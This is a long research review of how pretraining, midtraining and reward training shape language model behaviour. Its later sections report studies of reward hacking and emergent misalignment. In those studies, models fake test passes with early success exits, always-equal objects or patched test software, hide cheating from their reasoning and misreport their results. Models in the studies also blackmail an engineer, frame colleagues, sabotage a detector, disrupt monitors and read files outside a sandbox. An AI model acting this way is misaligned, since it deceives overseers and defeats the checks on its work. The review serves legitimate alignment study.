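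That comparison favours the documents, because there were about 2,800 of them for each matching question, while the safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests from users. Post-training also changed the effects of the earlier training. After it, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

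The experiment was also limited to small models and to two-answer questions that required no extended action. Training on the documents lowered the models' average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the pretraining runs to measure chance variation.

Timing mattered little in their results. The finished model's misalignment rate was 15.2 percent when the documents were added only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when they appeared throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a larger advantage for an early start. They inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the documents that their models read. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, starting at the beginning rather than near the end improved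 results by about 4 points for a smaller model and 19 for a larger one. The benefits shrank when post-training did not connect the assistant to the character that had written the reflections. The two groups used different documents and tests, so the best time to shape a character remains uncertain.

### What happens when live rewards follow

Tice and colleagues post-trained the model in two stages. It first learned to imitate 2.15 million example conversations through supervised fine-tuning. It then trained on about 270,000 pairs of answers, which raised the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. The model never received rewards for answers it had just produced, so training could not reinforce any trick it might have found for scoring well. The experiment therefore shows that a pretrained disposition can survive these kinds of post-training, but it did not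 test whether one can survive training that rewards the model's own answers.

Several groups have since added a stage of training on selected documents between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained two copies on about 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues. One copy got documents about well-behaved AIs, and the other got documents about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

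On the original two-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs usually scored about the same, and both generally did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Further reward training affected these scores more than the documents did, and it improved them on all but one of the conversational tests. The documents' effect hardly extended beyond situations that resembled them.

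Anthropic had more success with documents about its own model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate at which the model blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test from 65 to 19 percent. They then trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions already trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout.

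These rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the two conflicted. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

An experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a conflict. Models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some first read documents about dispatchers who followed a Charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions price. Others read about dispatchers who maximised profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit led to the same choice. In later cases where the two conflicted, models that had read about the Charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and models that had read about profit chose profit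 92 percent of the time.

Replacing just 164 of the demonstrations with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced these figures to 13 and 46 percent. In a further experiment with a different model, Baines and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with GRPO, which trains on rewards. After supervised training, documents about the Charter had raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points. After reward training without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and models with and without the documents both tended to favour profit. When the model reasoned in writing first, the documents had a moderate effect that reward training reduced only slightly.

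The 8-point result is surprising because both motives earned the same reward, so the basic training rule did not directly favour either. One possible explanation is that finding the cheapest crew is easier than applying several rules in order. Following the Charter perfectly earned just as much, but a model that tried to follow it and made mistakes would have earned less. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them. A reward can therefore weaken an inherited motive without opposing it, if acting on that motive takes more skill.

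Success also varies with the details of training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found that midtraining could limit the spread of bad behaviour after both supervised and reward training in a model with 120 billion parameters, but the effect was not reliable in models with 30 billion or 550 billion.

### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

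A stronger claim is that pretraining actively pulls a model back toward its pretrained behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. Because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, they treat the model as compressing a large dataset, such as pretraining text, together with a small one, such as alignment examples. They prove that adding a little new data changes the fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment set changes about 1,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

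In the first of two tests, they saved copies of a model at successive points in supervised training and trained each copy on another's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes as small as 0.0002. The two directions used different texts, so the gap may be partly due to some answers being easier to predict.

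Ji and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster, and the deterioration then levelled off. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The researchers interpret it as a return to the pretrained behaviour, but the bad examples also taught the models to behave badly, so the two effects are hard to separate.

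The theorem has a more basic limitation. It describes a model fitted to all the data at once, whereas developers train in stages and the latest data has the final influence. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, fewer than 100,000 tokens of conflicting examples outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier documents, the opposite of what would happen if the larger dataset always prevailed. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof assumes a particular distribution of data and that they did not test elasticity over a full course of training. Their experiments used no reinforcement learning.

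There is better support for the weaker claim that pretraining fills gaps left by later training, which requires no force pulling the model back. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 blackmailed people in tests largely because its safety training was mostly ordinary conversations, with almost nothing about acting as an agent with tools. In the unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from text about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

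### How far the comparison with an employee goes

An employer wants an employee's own motives to fill gaps in the incentives. In the sorting example, no test checks for sensible variable names, but a pretrained model tends to choose them because many programmers did. Similarly, Holmström and Milgrom's teacher works some hours without a bonus.

Baines and colleagues trained models on examples of five of the Charter's seven clauses and tested them on the other two. A model that had read about the whole Charter followed those two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for one that had not. For another model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. Dispositions the models already had before this training produced some of the behavior missing from the examples, but unreliably.

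The strength of a motive also matters, as it did for the manager who disliked departing from a preferred budget. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the Charter's choice cost than the cheapest crew. After training on examples that fitted both motives, the Charter models followed the rules about as often when doing so cost more. After training that included the 164 examples favouring profit, they followed the rules less often as the extra cost rose, so a small amount of training had made them more responsive to money.

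Consequences outside the job also support an employee's motives. A human mover, for example, expects to feel ashamed or lose work after breaking a vase. A model has only read about such consequences. It can also simulate many characters, so a different name or setting may change its behaviour.

A model can inherit bad behavior from pretraining, such as Claude 4's blackmail. If reward had only a small share in shaping the model's behavior, the blackmail would persist along with good habits like sensible variable names. Reward training that discouraged the blackmail would improve the model.

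Developers can also choose much of what a model learns before any reward is given. Chaigneau and Sahuguet's firm looks for a manager who already cares about what the firm can't measure, while a developer can write documents that might give the model such a character. Developers can thus influence work they can't measure without having to find a reward for it. But they can't confirm that this worked by asking the model. The Charter model that had mostly switched to profit still recited the Charter in conversation and claimed to prefer following the rules about as often as the model that did follow them.

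## How much of a model's skill the reward creates

An employee whose bonus depended on a coin toss would have no reason to work differently. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a similar scheme, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. They used GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba built for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 49.4 percent before training. It gained 21.4 points after 300 training steps with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers earned the reward.

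They also tried other rewards that had little to do with being right.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The odds of the coin hardly mattered as long as a reward was possible. When each answer had a one in a thousand chance of a reward, the model's performance fluctuated for longer but ended up in the same range. When the chance was zero, every answer earned 0 and the model did not change, as the formula for a constant reward predicts.

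Other models responded very differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Meta's Llama models showed clear improvement only when the reward carried some information about the right answer. With random rewards, they gained little or got worse. Every model went through the same reward process, so the difference must come from what the models were like before it.

Researchers dispute the size of the Qwen gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that papers like this one compare a trained model with an untrained one that has a poor prompt. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3 percent rather than 49.4. If the trained models' scores stay the same, random rewards add only 6.5 points from that higher start, and correct rewards add 14.2. Shao and colleagues also report, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that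 a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points. This makes the random-reward result less impressive as a training result, but it strengthens the case that the model already had the skill, because text with no mathematical content could bring it out.

### Why noise can improve a model

Before training, 65 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for answers in plain language. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6 percent. If each style had kept its accuracy, that change alone would have added about 10 percentage points to the model's overall accuracy.

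To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made untrained models begin every answer with a sentence saying they would use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. So pushing a model toward code can help or harm it, depending on how well it uses code to answer.

Random rewards alone don't explain why the model shifts toward code. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the rewarded answers are good, most of the penalised ones are too. Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. A trainer often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by a set fraction, commonly 20 percent. A token that starts at 1 percent reaches this limit at 1.2 percent, but one that starts at 90 percent never does, because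 its limit would be 108 percent. Random rewards could therefore favour whatever the model already does often. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways, the reliable gain disappeared, though some runs still improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping sometimes declined. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens in this model, and calculated that the random pushes were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because random pushes mostly cancel over hundreds of updates while small pushes in a constant direction add up. The conflicting runs are stronger evidence, but both teams saw large differences between repeats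 of the same experiment, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, cites an experiment in which researchers gave models the opening of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Results on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, fit this idea. On the 2024 questions, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between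 −0.4 and +4.5 points.

But memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. Qwen stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, and later work found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems that could not have been in any model's pretraining data.

Chen and colleagues think the strength of the model matters most. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training became unstable and its score collapsed. QwQ-32B, a larger Qwen model, also improved. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. The Llama result is poor evidence against memorisation, because Chen and colleagues note that both models behind it show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

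They support their view with a calculation. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, accurate rewards give the correct answers a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G, before the division by the standard deviation. Random rewards lose that amount on average. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. But the average advantage under random rewards is zero in both cases, so the calculation explains why strong models are steadier under random rewards but not why they improve.

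### The same answers and rewards in two networks

If a model's strength mattered only through the quality of its answers, two networks trained on the same answers should learn the same things. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using two copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in training. The earlier copy was saved at the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The later one was trained on just 5 billion more, from a selected mixture with more mathematics and other focused material.

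Each copy wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems. Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to the answers and trained both copies on both sets of answers, 16 times each, so the two copies always received identical answers with identical rewards.

| Who wrote the answers | Copy in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
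| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy learned more from both sets. One of its runs went from 13.5 to 80 percent when trained on answers from a model that was nearly always wrong. That run accounts for almost all of the 4.5-point average, so the lower half of the table is better evidence of a general difference. The answers and rewards can't explain the difference, because they were the same for both copies.

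In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with strings of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, training with random rewards raised a slightly later copy's accuracy on real problems from 20.5 percent to as high as 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. The instruction alone was enough to bring out behaviour that training could then strengthen.

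A model's starting accuracy also doesn't determine how much it can gain from a good reward. Two copies of OLMo that both began at 3.5 percent reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs with correct rewards. The log-odds account of rare behaviour would treat them alike, but they may differ in how much success on one problem helps with the next.

### What a well-aimed reward adds

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that reward alone shapes a trained model. A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so any gains from training on it must come from pretraining, the prompts and quirks of the training rule, and which runs benefit is a matter of chance.

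Reward can greatly improve a model that already has some ability to build on. The earlier OLMo copy gained an average of 4.3 points when Mao and colleagues trained it on random rewards for its own fresh answers. With correct rewards it gained 79.5, and every run finished between 61.5 and 90.5 percent. The network and the problems were the same, so the information in the reward accounts for the difference of about 75 points. A much younger copy, after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, gained less than a point from either reward.

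Even for Qwen, dividing 21.4 by 29.1 doesn't show that pretraining supplied 74 percent of the improvement, because random and correct rewards changed the model in different ways. With random rewards, it wrote more and more code, whereas with correct rewards, its use of code rose sharply and then declined as its reasoning in plain language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the correct rewards taught it something.

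Noise in a reward has surprisingly little effect as long as some information remains. If a checker wrongly rewards a fraction f of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fraction m of good ones, the average learning signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − f − m, before GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Rewarding answers by coin toss makes this factor zero. Noise is a reason to weaken a worker's incentive, but a network mostly takes longer to learn from a weak signal. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, which leaves a factor of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without the noise. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were wrong.

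A reward can strongly influence a model's skill, and errors that the model can learn to exploit can nearly wipe that skill out. In one experiment in the survey, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate checker.

### How far reward training moves a model

Correct rewards can greatly change a model's results while leaving most of the model unchanged. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on answers written by someone else. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

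Researchers trained dozens of models with either reinforcement learning or supervised training, varied the settings, and compared the best results of each method. As the models trained by reinforcement learning improved on a new task, their scores on unrelated tests barely changed. Supervised training could reach similar performance on the new task, but those models lost much of what they could do before. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with sharp losses on other tasks.

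How much a model forgot depended on how far it had moved from its starting point, which Shenfeld and colleagues measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average difference between the log probabilities that two models give to the same answers. In the sorting example, the policy starts with 29 percent of its probability on real sorting and 1 percent on stored answers. If training removes the buggy programs and keeps the other two kinds in the same proportion, the new policy passes every test, and its divergence from the start is ln(1/0.30), or about 1.2. If a developer instead trains the model to imitate only programs with stored answers, the new policy also passes every test, but its divergence is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

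Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1 and under some simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the policy closest to the starting one among those that always succeed. They call this tendency "RL's Razor". The result fits the earlier one for the natural gradient, which leaves the ratio between equally good behaviours unchanged.

A model in reinforcement learning stays close to where it started because it trains on its own answers, which already had a reasonable probability, and not because of the reward itself. Training only on the model's own successes, without penalising failures, kept it about as close as GRPO did. A method that penalised failures but took its answers from elsewhere moved the model as far as ordinary supervised training. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, Shenfeld and colleagues could work out the nearest perfect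 solution exactly, and a network trained to imitate it forgot even less than one trained on rewards.

The reward determines which answers can remain after training, and the starting model largely determines how probability is divided among them. The starting model therefore matters a great deal when many kinds of answer earn full reward. If only one rare kind does, even the successful policy closest to the starting model may be very far from it, but enough training will still reach that policy if the model ever produces such an answer.

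### Whether reward training adds new solutions

A model that practises on its own answers might only become more reliable at what it could already do. To find out, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

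pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves in 1 percent of attempts adds almost nothing to its score at k = 1 (one attempt), but the model has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Training raises the first to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each, the average chance of at least one success falls from about 96 to 50 percent. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics as GRPO training went on.

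| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reward training more than quadrupled the success rate on a single attempt at the training problems, but slightly reduced the number of problems solved at least once in repeated attempts. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a Qwen model solved 23 at least once before reward training and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23. The untrained model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions.

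Lucky guesses could have inflated the untrained models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one of the easier sets of mathematics problems, the untrained model had reached the right answer to 25 very hard ones, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The pattern was the same on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck. The measure can also detect new abilities, since a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts.

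The narrowing is less certain than the lack of growth. Yue and colleagues compared six training methods. After 150 steps, the models trained with three of them scored 0.1 to 0.6 points higher than the untrained model on new problems, with 256 attempts at each problem. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the untrained model had not.

Pretraining seems to make reward training possible and also limit it. A network can learn Go from random play because the game has few enough moves for it to win sometimes by chance. A network that produced random words would never produce a proof by chance, so it needs pretraining to get any reward at all. After pretraining, though, nearly everything it tries resembles the text it was pretrained on.

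The reward can still be strong even if it creates no new skill. The earlier OLMo copy solved problems 2.5 percent of the time on average, and a model that solved every problem at that rate would solve nearly all of them within 256 attempts. Training that raised its accuracy to 82 percent might therefore not increase the number of problems it solves within 256 attempts, but it would make a useless model useful. Similarly, Safelite's piece rates raised output without teaching experienced installers how to fit windows.

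### Longer training and new combinations of skills

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether more training would take a model past its starting point. In their own experiments, longer training had the opposite effect, as the table shows, but 450 steps is a short training run. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 slightly improved the results at large k, though the untrained model remained ahead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training on a planned sequence of tasks can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with.

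There is good reason to expect this for tasks that combine several skills. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 10 percent of the time. It solves a two-step problem about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough for training to reinforce. It solves a six-step problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never include a success. If training on two-step problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, and the improvement carries over to longer problems, the model will solve the six-step problem 53 percent of the time. By Yue and colleagues' measure, this would be a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

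Mao and colleagues included a task that required models to look up invented facts, sometimes by combining two of them. Training with correct rewards brought an early pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2 to 97.5 percent on this task, where guessing would score 25 percent. The same checkpoint reached only 8.5 percent on arithmetic. So rewards can make a model good at combining facts long before they can make it good at arithmetic. The experiment did not test whether the skill carried over to longer chains of facts than the model had practised.

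Almost all of these findings come from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their result holds for the largest models, and Shao and colleagues limit their interpretation to the amounts of reward training that open projects can run. The 2026 experiments on larger models such as o3 mainly studied conduct rather than skill.

AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to what the largest models can do. But we can't tell from a solved problem how much of the skill came from reward training, pretraining, or a longer search. To find out, a developer would have to give the same large model many attempts at each problem before and after reward training, and train another copy on random rewards for comparison.

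## When reward training overrides the character a model started with

Documents about good character kept their effect on a small Claude model when later rewards favoured the same conduct. Rewarding cheating is a harder test because it encourages conduct that goes against a helpful assistant's character. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using coding environments from Claude's real training.

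### Cheating in real training environments

The researchers started with a pretrained model and described three ways to fake a pass on a programming test, using artificial documents for some versions of the model and the prompt for others. The crudest trick makes the program exit with the code for success before any test runs. Another returns an object that Python treats as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The third alters the testing software so that it records failures as passes. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks where these tricks earned full reward.

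The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of unrelated misconduct. On some questions about its goals, it reasoned more than half the time about how to look aligned while hiding other aims. When asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 percent of the time. No reward had favoured either behaviour. Safety training on ordinary conversations then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

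The experiment shows that rewards can make a model routinely use tricks it already knows, and that the change in its behavior can spread well beyond programming. The researchers supplied the tricks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would discover them by itself.

Outsiders could not check this on Claude, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models in March 2026 (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They used two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. They chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent, so cheating was the easiest way to earn a reward. In one version, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most settings.

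The wider misconduct was much less consistent. The smaller Olmo model, trained on about 70,000 documents about the tricks and then on rewards, framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials of one test. A second run of the same training gave 39 percent, and the larger Olmo model's two runs gave 25 and 15 percent. On most other tests the rates stayed at 10 percent or below. The largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned than before when the documents were combined with the prompt.

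Golechha and colleagues also trained copies of the models in environments where the tricks did not work. The smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly toward misconduct, so cheating may not account for all of its increase in misconduct. For two of the four models, the documents alone had raised misalignment before reward training began. The team suggests that open models may not associate cheating with immorality as strongly as Claude does, or that three tricks are few enough to memorise without learning anything general.

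The models in these experiments might have learned a tendency to cheat from earlier reward training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) avoids this problem by using two small models from late 2024, before training on checkable answers became standard. One of them, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that graded it. According to Gupta and Joshi, it ended up cheating 99.9 percent of the time and solving 1.2 percent of problems honestly. Its first attempts to cheat failed and it went back to ordinary answers, but later attempts worked and soon replaced them. Few honest answers earned a reward, so once the cheat worked, training had little else to reinforce.

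### How often current models cheat

Developers now train against this behaviour, and the rates have fallen on several tests. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of programming problems that had no honest solution, compared with 45 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card. A prompt against cheating lowered the rate to 20 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. But the same kind of prompt raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24 to 31.6 percent on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer.

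OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement reports a larger improvement on a related test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

In Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught incidents in less than 0.01 percent of completions, and in those the model was trying to finish the user's task. During outside testing, a partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sealed environment to read files outside it. The percentage covers all monitored work, most of which presumably offers no reason to cheat, so it isn't comparable with cheating rates on impossible problems.

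The newest figures come from an independent benchmark of situations that tempt a model to cheat. In November 2026, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Almost all of Fable's cheating occurred in two of the environments. Fable had reported slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and its account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected the graders had made mistakes. Fable also exploited a known flaw in a task from a public benchmark, and peralice tentatively concluded that it games weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Fable also cheats less when a prompt mentions a benchmark, so the 10 percent figure may understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

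### The same cheat with a different lesson

Emergent misalignment, the spread of a narrow fault to unrelated behaviour, takes its name from *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time.

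A second model, trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a class on computer security, showed no such change. Both models had learned to write insecure code, but in the second case the code was a reasonable answer to a reasonable request. This fits the account that training makes the assistant more like whatever character would have given the answer.

Inoculation prompting is a training method based on this finding. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) change the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour. For instance, if some training examples contain programs that merely pass the tests, the prompt requests code that works on the given tests and fails on other inputs. The developer removes this request when people use the model. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly produced the behaviour before training worked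 best.

The arithmetic of log-odds suggests why. Suppose a model cheats 1 percent of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90 percent of the time when the prompt asks it to. Training that raises cheating to 99 percent must add 9.2 to the log-odds under the ordinary prompt, but only 2.4 under the prompt that asks for cheating. The request already makes cheating likely, so training has to change the model less. Even if the whole change carried over to ordinary use, a model trained with the request would cheat about 10 percent of the time under the ordinary prompt, compared with 99 percent for a model trained without it.

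MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training in Anthropic's environments that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misconduct on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. The instruction left the tests and rewards the same and changed only whether cheating counted as misbehavior.

The open replication did not clearly reproduce this. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, from one that requested cheating to one that forbade it. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when the prompt requested it. In two of the tests, framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor, it misbehaved most after training with the prompts meant to inoculate it. The runs penalized the model for moving away from its starting policy. The team later found that this penalty could reduce emergent misalignment,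 so there may have been little for inoculation to prevent.

Inoculation also leaves models able to behave badly under some prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, describes models trained on insecure code with a prompt calling them malicious and evil. They behaved normally under ordinary prompts but readily gave misaligned answers when the prompt was "You are evil". Even "You write insecure code" had some of this effect. The models had learned the trait and connected it to certain prompts.

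A prompt can also change how openly a model cheats. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on programming tasks with a description of the available tricks. Almost all the programs that passed were cheats, whatever the prompt said about cheating. Prompts against cheating delayed it and reduced it modestly. The table shows how often the models, when they cheated, acknowledged it in their written reasoning.

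| What the prompt said about cheating | Qwen coder, 14B | Qwen coder, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please do it | 98% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| It is allowed | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Neutral | 2% | 98% | 20% | 100% |
| Do not do it | 1% | 0% | 4% | 89% |
| It is misaligned | 1% | 2% | 59% | 90% |

When a behaviour was forbidden but still rewarded, the two Qwen models learned to cheat without admitting it. Gemma still admitted it nearly every time, so this effect also depended on the model.

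Models that misbehave during training don't always take on a malicious character either. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes a model that took misaligned actions in reward training but never adopted a villain's persona in its reasoning. The model also gave no misaligned answers on two of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues used.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

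Rewarding only honest work does not always prevent this, as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave a model programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, along with a prompt that encouraged it to cheat. They threw away every answer that special-cased the wrong test, deleted the encouragement from the prompts, and trained the model on what was left. Every final answer in the training set was honest, but afterwards the model cheated more often, even on the same kind of problem.

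The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of it mentioned a test, 32 percent included an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent included the observation that one of them was wrong. Much of the rest looked innocent. Because the data set had only 146 examples, the researchers could search by hand for cheats that the automatic check had missed. They removed the two or three they found.

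GRPO could produce a similar effect, because it reinforces every word of a successful answer equally. If a model spends a page considering how to fool the tests and then solves the problem properly, even a perfect grader reinforces that page along with the solution. But live reward training would also penalise any cheating that followed, whereas the model in this experiment only imitated a fixed set of answers. A correct reward therefore has some chance of repairing the damage, if the grader can recognise the cheating.

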